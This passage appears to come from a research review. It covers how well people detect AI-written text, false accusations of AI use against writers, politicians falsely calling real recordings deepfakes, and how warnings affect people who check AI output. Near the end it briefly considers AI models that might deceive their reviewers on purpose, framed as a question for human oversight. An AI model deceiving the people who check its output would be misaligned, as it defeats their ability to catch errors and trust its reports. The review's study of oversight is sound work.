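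Judges had to reject one partner even if both seemed perfectly human, so the 73% doesn't mean that they found nearly three quarters of people machine-like. The threshold doesn't affect this kind of choice, as with Mai and colleagues' paired clips. Jones and Bergen regard the format as a harder test for the machine than judging one partner alone, since the judge can compare the machine directly with a person and knows the base rate. Outside the laboratory, a reader usually has a single text and no idea how common AI writing is, and can keep any suspicion private.

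Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, came closer to that situation. Their 786 participants worked on tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which included one or two unlabelled AI teammates. Afterwards, participants classified each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". They classified 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI.

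Those rates give a d′ of about 0.12, which could be chance. They also give a c of about 0.5, which means people leaned towards believing that a teammate was human. The messages contained enough information for software to tell the AI teammates from the humans with high accuracy, but participants relied on impressions such as fast replies, fluency and a scripted manner, which had little to do with who was human.

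### What readers take as signs of AI

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, identified features of text that mislead readers. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. In the three main experiments, they judged correctly 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor feedback after each answer helped much.

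The readers agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they weren't guessing at random. They tended to make the same mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues therefore compared the features that made readers suspect AI with the features that AI profiles actually had.

| Feature of a profile | Effect on readers | What it actually indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | More likely to suspect AI | AI |
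| Repetition | More likely to suspect AI | AI |
| Grammatical problems | More likely to suspect AI | A human author |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | More likely to suspect AI | A human author |
| Writing about family, or in the first person | Less likely to suspect AI | Nothing |

A separate group marked whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without judging who wrote them. A simple rule based on their marks for nonsense and repetition would have identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who had to say "AI" or "human". Asking directly about AI apparently led readers to bring in beliefs that kept them from noticing what they otherwise could have.

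Such beliefs are also easy to exploit. When the researchers selected AI profiles with features that readers trusted, readers judged 65.7% of them to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Experience can make a large difference, though. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine freelancers to judge 60 articles each, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely used AI systems or never used them for writing. The other five often used them to write or edit.

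| Readers | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles (Jakesch and colleagues) | 48% | 48% | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Group chats (Yan and colleagues) | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Articles, little experience (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Articles, much experience (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 4% | 3.2 | 0.15 |

(The first row comes from the follow-up experiments and leaves out the specially selected profiles. Except for the group chats, d′ follows from the average percentages and is approximate.)

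The inexperienced readers rejected half of the genuine articles, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers looked for words that AI systems overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. They had received no training or feedback from the researchers. Over five rounds with different models and attempts to disguise the AI text, their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

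Individual experts were less reliable. One rejected 30% of the genuine articles in the round that used Claude, and another missed every AI article in the round with the most heavily disguised texts. General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Yan and colleagues found no link between knowledge of AI and accuracy, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent one. Chat messages may be too short to show the habits that experienced readers recognise in an article.

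By Bayes' rule, these rates mean that if AI wrote a tenth of articles, only about 11% of the inexperienced readers' accusations would be correct. About 72% of the experienced readers' accusations would be correct, so more than a quarter of the writers they accused would still be innocent.

### Writers under suspicion

In three experiments reported in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed people press releases beside the names and photographs of invented freelancers. There was some evidence that participants suspected men of using AI more than they suspected women, and people with East Asian names more than those with names typical of white Americans. Participants who suspected AI use rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the freelancer, regardless of who the freelancer was supposed to be. They may have suspected AI because they disliked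 the writing, so the experiments don't show how much harm the suspicion itself did.

Everyone in those experiments had to consider whether a freelancer had used AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for unprompted suspicion in 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. Of these reviews, 4.4% accused a book of being written by AI. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), but no more than 5.7% in any other category.

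A book about generative AI may therefore prime its readers to blame dull prose on a chatbot. But Dibia points out that such books may also contain more AI text, and several were self-published titles in which reviewers independently found specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Nobody knows which accusations were true, so these percentages are not false-positive rates. Reviews of books published before ChatGPT would give a cleaner measure, since those books can't contain its prose.

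The same uncertainty surrounds the best-known case of 2026. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, had a two-book offer for his first crime novel, reported at more than $2 million. People who had read the manuscript began saying that it looked like AI, and his agents withdrew it within days (Illingworth, *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, 2026). Falade denies using AI and cites time-stamped drafts, notes and messages. His agent said that the agency could no longer substantiate what it had been told about the book (SmarterArticles, *Guilty Until Proven Human*, 2026). The case shows that readers' suspicion can lead agents to withdraw a book, but it doesn't show that the readers were wrong.

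*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. These are self-reports, so some of the accusations may have been correct. The accusations may have come from a teacher's judgment, detection software or both.

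Software makes different mistakes from human readers. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a test by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Detectors can do much better on professional prose. One called Pangram wrongly flagged 2% of the human-written articles in the tests by Russell and colleagues, but that figure may not hold for fiction or for writing by language learners.

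Disputes over AI use in publishing often involve the detection company Pangram. After social-media users claimed that the horror novel *Shy Girl* was mostly AI-generated, Pangram estimated that AI had written about 78% of it, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report. Hachette cancelled the American edition. The author, Mia Ballard, denies writing with AI and says an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published version. In France, by contrast, the accusation against the prizewinning novelist Thélyson Orélien began with a Pangram result, according to Kahl's *The Author Who Never Used AI* (2026). In an academic case, Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026) reported that Sweden's research misconduct committee had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, over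 supposed signs of AI in a book.

Writers may respond to the threat of detection by changing how they write. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had seen a warning about AI detection with texts by writers who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. Other writers now use software that records their typing and revisions, so they can respond if accused of using AI. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told WIRED that such a record can't settle whether the writer used AI, because someone can type out AI-generated text word for word.

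## Politicians who call true stories fake

Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, two American law professors, coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a dishonest person gains by dismissing genuine evidence, such as a recording, as fake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), they argued that this benefit grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because more people will find the denial plausible. If they are right, general warnings about deepfakes make these denials a little more believable.

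A denial differs from a general warning because it concerns one story or recording and comes from someone with an obvious reason to lie. A general warning lowers belief in whatever people see next, and one such warning made viewers doubt a genuine clip of Mitt Romney. People can also doubt genuine footage that nobody has denied.

### Two ways a false denial might work

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, describe two strategies. The first, "informational uncertainty", makes people unsure what is true. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister Alfonso Dastis replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. He did not have to prove that any particular picture was fake. In the second, "oppositional rallying", a politician blames his enemies to give supporters a reason to stand by him. Jim Fouts, an American mayor,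 said that his opponents had released "phony, engineered tapes" of him insulting women and Black people, although experts had confirmed the recordings.

Creating doubt should work best on people with no strong loyalties, and rallying should work best on the politician's own party.

How much room there is for doubt depends on how common people think fakes are and how well they can recognize one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to a recording that has passed a check for fakes. If *b* is the share of such recordings that a voter believes to be fake, and *H* and *F* are the hit rate and false-positive rate of the check, the chance that the recording is fake anyway is

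*b*(1 − *H*) / [*b*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*)]

People can check a recording by watching or listening to it themselves. The hit and false-positive rates were 87% and 15% for video in Groh's first experiment, and 42% and 38% for Lavan's listeners with voice clones. Suppose a voter with the corresponding rates accepts a video or voice recording as genuine.

| Believed share of fakes | Remaining doubt about a video | Remaining doubt about a voice recording |
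|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 13% | 48% |

By this reasoning, a politician should find it much easier to disown an audio recording than a video, and easier still once people believe that fakes are everywhere.

The formula leaves out the denial itself. A denial should increase doubt about a recording only if politicians deny fake recordings more often than real ones. If they deny every fake recording and half of the real ones, a denial doubles the odds that the recording is fake. If they deny all the real ones too, a denial gives voters no reason to doubt the recording.

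### Denials of written reports

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it. Most participants read the remark, and the rest watched a short video of it.

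The politician then stayed silent or gave a response that the researchers had written. In the message designed to create doubt, the politician said that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there," according to Williamson's summary of the research, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. The rallying message was that opponents would say anything to hurt the politician, and that "my supporters know who's really on their side." Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers.

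The table gives the changes in support in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Written report | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt message against silence, February 2021 | +0.19 | No clear effect |
| Rallying message against silence, February 2021 | +0.15 | No clear effect |
| Doubt message against silence, November 2022 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| Rallying message against silence, November 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |
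| Doubt message against silence, four experiments combined | +0.17 | – |
| Rallying message against silence, four experiments combined | +0.21 | – |
| Doubt message against an apology, October 2021 | +0.10 | Not tested |
| Doubt message against a plain denial, October 2021 | +0.06 (could be chance) | Not tested |

These effects are modest but politically useful. In the February 2021 experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and heard nothing from the politician said they would not support him or her. After either denial, the figure was 32% to 34%. In the November 2022 experiment, a denial lowered the share from 58% to about 49%.

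The denials also worked on people from the other party. The rallying message raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and by 0.17 among members of the other. The doubt message did not affect independents more strongly than the politician's own party, although Schiff and colleagues had expected it to. Neither message worked mainly on the people it should have suited best, so perhaps the choice of strategy matters less than the claim in both messages that the story is false.

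The comparison with a plain denial supports the same conclusion. Politicians have always denied embarrassing stories, so the experiment would show that the age of deepfakes has given liars a new advantage only if calling a story misinformation worked better than saying "I never said that". The difference of 0.06 is too small and uncertain to show this. Schiff and colleagues suggest that plain denials may also have become more believable, but there is no earlier version of the experiment to test this against. The liar's dividend in these results may therefore be mostly the ordinary benefit of denial.

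### Did people believe the denials?

In three of the experiments, the denials had no significant effect on whether people believed "the story", but that phrase could mean either the scandal or the politician's version of it. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician "really said" the words. Of the people who had heard no response, 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the doubt message and 35% after the rallying message.

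So more than half of the participants were unconvinced even before the politician denied the story. The researchers had removed most signs of each story's source so that participants would react to the politician rather than to a newspaper or channel. An unsourced quotation is weak evidence, and a politician would probably find it harder to dismiss a report from an outlet that readers trust.

Support for the politician rose in experiments where measured belief in the denial did not, so some people may have supported the politician for other reasons, such as standing up to the media. People who believed the denial also supported the politician more, but this doesn't show that belief increased support, because people are more inclined to believe a politician they already like.

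Schiff and colleagues expected the lies to damage general trust in the media, but the lies had no measurable effect compared with silence. Trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among people who had heard no response. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the doubt message than after an apology, probably because a politician who apologizes confirms that the media got the story right. However, one lie about one story is very limited exposure, and the experiments did not test what happens when politicians repeat such claims for years.

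A fact-check may cancel the benefit to the politician. In an experiment from spring 2021, some participants read the doubt message followed by a statement rejecting it, and the politician then got no more support than one who had stayed silent. But in that experiment the doubt message alone raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, about half the combined figure and barely distinguishable from zero. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a fact-check would cancel a larger gain, or that it would still work a week after the doubt message.

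### Why video held up better, and whether it still does

In the February 2021 experiment, both denials worked significantly better against text than against video. The obvious explanation is that people trust what they can see. Another is that the messages differed. Politicians in the text condition said the story was false, while those in the video condition said the video was a deepfake. People may find it harder to believe that somebody went to the trouble of making a deepfake than that a politician was misquoted.

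By November 2022, the rallying message had some effect against video as well. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes (the share who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%), or that the midterm elections had stirred up party loyalties. The two experiments also recruited people through different survey companies, which could explain the difference. It is also possible that nothing had changed, since the earlier experiment had only about 420 people in each video group and could well have missed an effect of 0.14. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* raises the possibility that such false claims will work better as awareness grows. One positive result out of four is weak evidence of a trend, but all of these data predate the video generators now available to the public.

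Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tried again with video in early 2024. They showed 182 participants recruited in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, speaking with a slur and long pauses. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented statement that the clip was a deepfake.

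| Average rating from 1 to 7 | After the apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan's leadership ability | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Phelan's video looks manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Comey's video looks manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

The deepfake claim worked clearly better than the apology, and again there was no significant effect on trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues take this as evidence that politicians do benefit from falsely calling a video a deepfake, contrary to the earlier results. They point out that half of Schiff's videos were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny, whereas few Germans would have seen the videos in the new study.

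But the two sets of experiments don't really conflict, because Schiff and colleagues compared denials of video with silence. Grohmann and colleagues didn't test silence, so the gap they found between lying and apologizing could mean that the lie helped, the apology hurt, or both. The apology probably hurt a good deal. Participants rated whether the politician seemed competent and reliable, and slurred speech might be due to tiredness or illness until the politician admits to drinking. That would also explain why the gap in leadership ratings was about one standard deviation, whereas the doubt message beat an apology by only 0.10 in Schiff and colleagues' experiment with text.

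The ratings of the video fit this reading. The belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. Even people who had read Phelan's apology were, on average, undecided about whether his video was genuine, so they had apparently been unsure from the start.

Neither team tested audio on its own, which Schiff and colleagues list as an open question. This is the most important gap in the research because listeners are bad at recognizing cloned voices.

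Both teams used only real scandals, so their experiments show how many people a politician can win over by lying, but not whether people believe honest denials more readily than dishonest ones. Testing that would require invented scandals as well. Videos seem to be hard for politicians to disown whether or not they are true. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake scandal videos did substantial harm to an innocent politician's reputation while text-only fakes did not, although journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm.

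### Doubt without a denial

People sometimes reject genuine footage of a politician they support even when the politician hasn't called it fake. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

People also call real footage fake during wars. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that used the word "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". They analysed the 1,231 that remained after they removed news links, duplicates and other unsuitable posts. Users called real media fake in 60 of these and correctly pointed out signs of a deepfake in only 11. Many of the false accusations concerned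 a video in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the video caused this, but people took it as proof that Putin was ill or in hiding. Another 85 tweets expressed a loss of trust in footage from the war, and 21 called the entire war a deepfake.

The 60 false alarms and 11 hits don't establish that people raise five false alarms for every deepfake they spot. A further 109 tweets commented on the quality of deepfakes, and many of these mocked a crude fake in which Volodymyr Zelensky surrendered, so plenty of people recognized a deepfake or had read about it in the news. The search also missed everyone who believed a deepfake and everyone who accepted genuine footage without comment, since neither group would have used the word "deepfake". A false-positive rate can't be calculated from such a sample. The sample is also limited to English, German and French,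 and some accounts may have belonged to propagandists.

In the tweets, people applied the accusation "deepfake" to computer graphics, to ideas and even to politicians they disliked. Reactions to educational deepfakes were often positive, especially to one of Putin asking for donations to Ukraine. But in 15 tweets, people responded to computer-generated videos from the Ukrainian government by distrusting other material from Ukraine, such as its evidence of Russian involvement in the MH17 plane crash. Twomey and colleagues conclude that campaigns to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in genuine videos. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they had no comparison group of Twitter users who had missed the campaigns.

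Early in Sudan's civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the commander of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and that any new footage of him was AI-generated or showed a double or a robot (Mohamed, 2026, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*). Prominent politicians backed the story. In a survey by the Sudanese fact-checkers Beam Reports, 378 respondents had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, and only 52.6% of them believed it was real.

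That figure is striking for video, and it fits the idea of rallying, since many people wanted Hemedti to be dead. But nobody can say how much of the doubt the AI story caused without knowing how many people would have doubted the footage anyway.

In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu posted what a New York Times headline called a "proof of life" video, as AI made people doubt what was real. The newspaper linked this to the liar's dividend, according to a reference in the online encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*. But Netanyahu was trying to convince people that a video was real, not to disown one, so this was general distrust rather than a liar's dividend. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup.

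### Leaked recordings and cloned voices

A clearer example of a politician disowning real audio also comes from Sudan. In July 2023, a leaked recording circulated in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men discussed the 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol posted a joint statement with one of them saying that AI had generated the recording, and argued that anyone could now imitate a voice, even a dead person's. Investigations found that the recording was authentic.

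Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% distrusted Ardol's post, 2.9% were uncertain and 1.9%, or two people, believed him. Some commenters gave good reasons, saying that AI could not yet produce several people talking over one another in local slang with inside jokes. Others just thought Ardol was a liar, and one told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake his voice.

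Mohamed compares these comments with 106 replies to a tweet that contained an actual deepfake, in which the army's leader seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. Of these commenters, 82.1% distrusted the tweet and 9.4% trusted it. Most people were therefore right in both cases, but this doesn't prove that they could tell real audio from fake by listening. Only 10.3% of the reasons for distrusting the deepfake tweet concerned AI, while 37% concerned the Israeli journalist who had posted it. Some commenters even accepted the fake audio and defended what the general seemed to say. Distrusting the person who posts something leads people to the right answer when that person is wrong, but it would also have led them to reject an honest denial from Ardol.

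The most-liked replies under a politician's post are also a poor sample of the public. People who believed Ardol may have had no reason to write, or their comments may have received few likes. The case is good evidence that an AI excuse can fail badly, but weak evidence of how often. Voice cloning has also improved since 2023, which may have weakened the commenters' best argument.

In the opinion column *Has AI now created a world of fake or unreliable evidence?*, Mbofana (2026) writes that prominent people in Zimbabwe respond to damaging leaked recordings "almost without exception" by blaming voice cloning. The column does not establish which recordings were genuine or how many people believed the denials. If the description is accurate, a denial there is now very weak evidence that a recording is fake.

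Politicians who call true stories fake hurt honest people most. On December 4, 2026, Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, said of a clip that seemed to contain her voice: "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) reports that she called its content deeply offensive and urged people to verify information before sharing it. Nothing in the report suggests that her denial was false. But a politician caught on a real recording could have issued the same statement, and a listener who knew nothing else about the clip couldn't tell which denial was true.

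Digital signatures that show where a recording came from would help in some cases. In the model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, nobody can plausibly disown a signed recording, but unsigned recordings become easier to disown once most genuine ones are signed. That is awkward for journalists, because the recordings that embarrass politicians often come from someone's hidden phone, and the person who leaks one may not want it to carry any trace of its origin.

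### The cheerleaders' video

The best-documented case of authorities accepting a false claim of fakery comes from outside politics. In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of sending coaches fake photos and videos that showed her daughter's cheerleading rivals naked, drinking or smoking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021). Ternovski and colleagues cite this case, in which the arresting officer judged by eye that a vaping video was a deepfake.

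The deepfake researcher Henry Ajder, quoted in Futurism, thought it "very, very unlikely" that someone like Spone could have made such a convincing fake. Chris Ume, who made the Tom Cruise deepfake that Lewis and colleagues later used in their experiment, said the video was real and the girl was denying she was in it. If he was right, a teenager's denial was enough to persuade the police and, through them, much of the world's press.

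A later update to the police notice on CrimeWatch said investigators could not confirm that anyone had falsified the video. By May, prosecutors had backtracked on the deepfake claim but still accused Spone of harassing the girls with anonymous messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County woman heading to trial for cyber harassment* (2021). Gizmodo states that the images and videos were real. Spone received three years' probation, appealed, and sued the district attorney, the officers and the family of one of the girls for defamation.

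Unlike Ardol, the girl had no public record of dishonesty, and the police had an unpleasant suspect and a new technology they did not understand. People who read the claim in the news had even less reason to doubt it, because it came from a district attorney rather than from someone with an embarrassing video to explain. The story inspired a television film called *Deadly Cheer Mom*. Newser's *Cheer Mom in 'Deepfake' Scandal Tells Her Side* (2024) observes that the news that Spone had never faked anything spread much less widely than the original story.

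## People who check AI output: what a warning does to their judgment

The police officer in the cheerleading case judged by eye whether a video was real. People who check an AI system's answers can often look up a fact, repeat a calculation or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. They also already know that AI produced the answer, so they have to decide whether it is correct.

People who check AI output can make the same two errors as people judging a video: they can accept a bad output (over-reliance) or reject a good one (under-reliance). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, so the same measures apply. Rejecting a bad output is a hit, and rejecting a good one is a false positive. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly, which requires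 sensitivity (d′), not just suspicion.

A warning is more likely to raise people's sensitivity to errors in AI output than to cloned voices. Someone who looks up an invented date will probably find the mistake, while listening harder to a very good clone may reveal nothing new. But this only works if the warning makes people check and they are able to do so.

### Readers warned about invented facts

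Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a notice modelled on the one ChatGPT carried at the time. They had GPT-3.5 answer general questions, confirmed that the answers were right, and then had it write two false versions of each, one with subtle inventions and one with glaring ones. In one example, a colour was white in the correct answer, pale violet in the subtle version, and neon green in the glaring version, where it was also a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

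Each of the 419 American participants saw 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. For about half the participants, every answer carried a notice that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of glaring inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |
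| Subtle inventions rated inaccurate | 25% | 32% |
| Glaring inventions rated inaccurate | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered trust in the invented answers but not in the genuine ones. The paper's test statistics suggest that any drop in the ratings of genuine answers was at most about 0.08 points, half the drop for subtle inventions and less than a third of the drop for glaring ones. This is some of the best evidence that a general warning can improve judgment. The similar warning that Ternovski and colleagues put above political videos made people doubt the real ones as well as the fakes.

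One likely reason for the difference is that readers could compare an answer with what they already knew, whereas Ternovski's viewers had nothing to compare a face with. Nahar and colleagues suggest that their participants, who were fairly well educated and used to technology, knew enough to benefit from extra care, and that the general population might not.

The test conditions also favored the warning more than normal use would. Two thirds of the answers were false, and the model had made things up on request. Its unprompted mistakes might look more like its correct answers. Even with the warning, people recognized fewer than a third of the subtle inventions, and they were no less willing to "like" or share invented answers.

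### Easy checks that people skip

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants play clinicians who sorted tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. Its ten errors were visible to anyone who looked, and all were on samples with the same narrow majority of one colour.

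In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased.

| Message | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
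| Experiment 1: none | 71% | 5% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 80% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: none | 70% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 83% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: none | 65% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 68% | 5% |

(The last column covers the samples with an equally narrow majority of the other colour. On the remaining samples, almost everyone was right.)

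Warned people followed less of the wrong advice in the first two experiments, but in the third the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. Rejections of correct advice hardly rose in any of the three. That is encouraging, but reviewers could usually confirm correct advice with a glance at the sample, so even a very suspicious one had little reason to reject it. A harder task would leave more room for false rejections.

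In the third experiment, some people worked without the AI. They misjudged only 4% of the samples on which the AI gave the others wrong advice, while people who had both the AI and the warning misjudged 32% of them. The warning therefore prevented very few of the errors that the bad advice caused.

Knowing how often the system failed did not stop people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, people told nothing about the system's accuracy followed wrong advice most often, even though their later estimate of its error rate, 22%, was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Vicente and Matute recommend telling users a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. The group told "20% wrong" did best, but not significantly better than the group told "80% correct".

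Trained professionals also follow wrong advice. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which people reading mammograms were right about 80% of the time when the software's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped to 20% among inexperienced readers and 46% among very experienced ones. The review also describes clinicians reading chest X-rays who followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

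But profession and task seem to matter. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on people using AI systems for practical tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, a notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. In the experiments on fake images, pictures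 of typical flaws also worked better than general information.

### Rejecting good advice along with the bad

Bo, Wan and Anderson measured both errors on harder tasks in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). Their 397 American participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had made good half the time and bad half the time, and answered again.

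One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. For a fourth, they removed the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. The results below are for logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

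| Form of the advice | Bad advice rejected | Good advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Final answer removed | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

(The last two columns follow from the percentages.)

Highlighting mostly made people reject more advice, both good and bad, although the rise for good advice could be due to chance. The disclaimer apparently helped people reject bad advice without rejecting more good advice. Bo and colleagues say it was the only one of the three measures that improved appropriate reliance. But they made twelve comparisons, testing each measure against plain advice on the logic questions and under three definitions of reliance in the jar task. Only one was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance.

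The jar task gives further reason for doubt. If moving more than halfway to the model's number counts as accepting it, the disclaimer raised rejections of bad advice from 39% to 47% and of good advice from 20% to 26%. Sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.56, so people became more reluctant to follow the model but no better at telling good advice from bad. Removing the final answer had a similar but much larger effect. If any move towards the number counts as accepting it, removing the answer raised rejections of bad advice from 15% to 43% and of good advice from 9% to 33%, while d′ stayed close to 0.3.

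The researchers used a disclaimer to ask people to verify the advice, but had also asked them not to consult other sources. People could check the advice only by reasoning, and many couldn't solve the logic questions, of which they had answered 36% correctly on their own. A reminder to verify might help reviewers more when they can look things up.

### Reviewers who never learn the answer

People also reject a lot of good advice when nobody has warned them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.3). Because three quarters of the advice was correct, more than two thirds of the overrides were mistakes. Richer displays made people accept more advice of both kinds but did not make them better at spotting errors.

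In a second example, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were lies with help from an AI lie detector. Given one lie and one true statement, the AI alone would rate the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time, but people who saw its verdicts would do so only 76% of the time. They wrongly dismissed the AI's confident accusations, which fits Levine's view that people tend to believe one another.

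Feedback might correct such habits. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. People who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

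A consistently wrong adviser thus lost influence only if people found out about its errors. Feedback probably also explains why only some viewers in the video experiments adjusted to the share of fakes. Reviewers who see the outcome of each case may not need a warning. Many others find out about a mistake only if somebody complains, which nobody does when a reviewer rejects a correct output.

Nahar, Bo, and Vicente and Matute tested warnings that a model might be mistaken or biased, not that it might deceive people on purpose. A reviewer who suspected deception would have reason to doubt even the most convincing answers, so a warning about deception could do more harm to reviewers' judgment of good output.

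### When the reviewer's own answer is wrong

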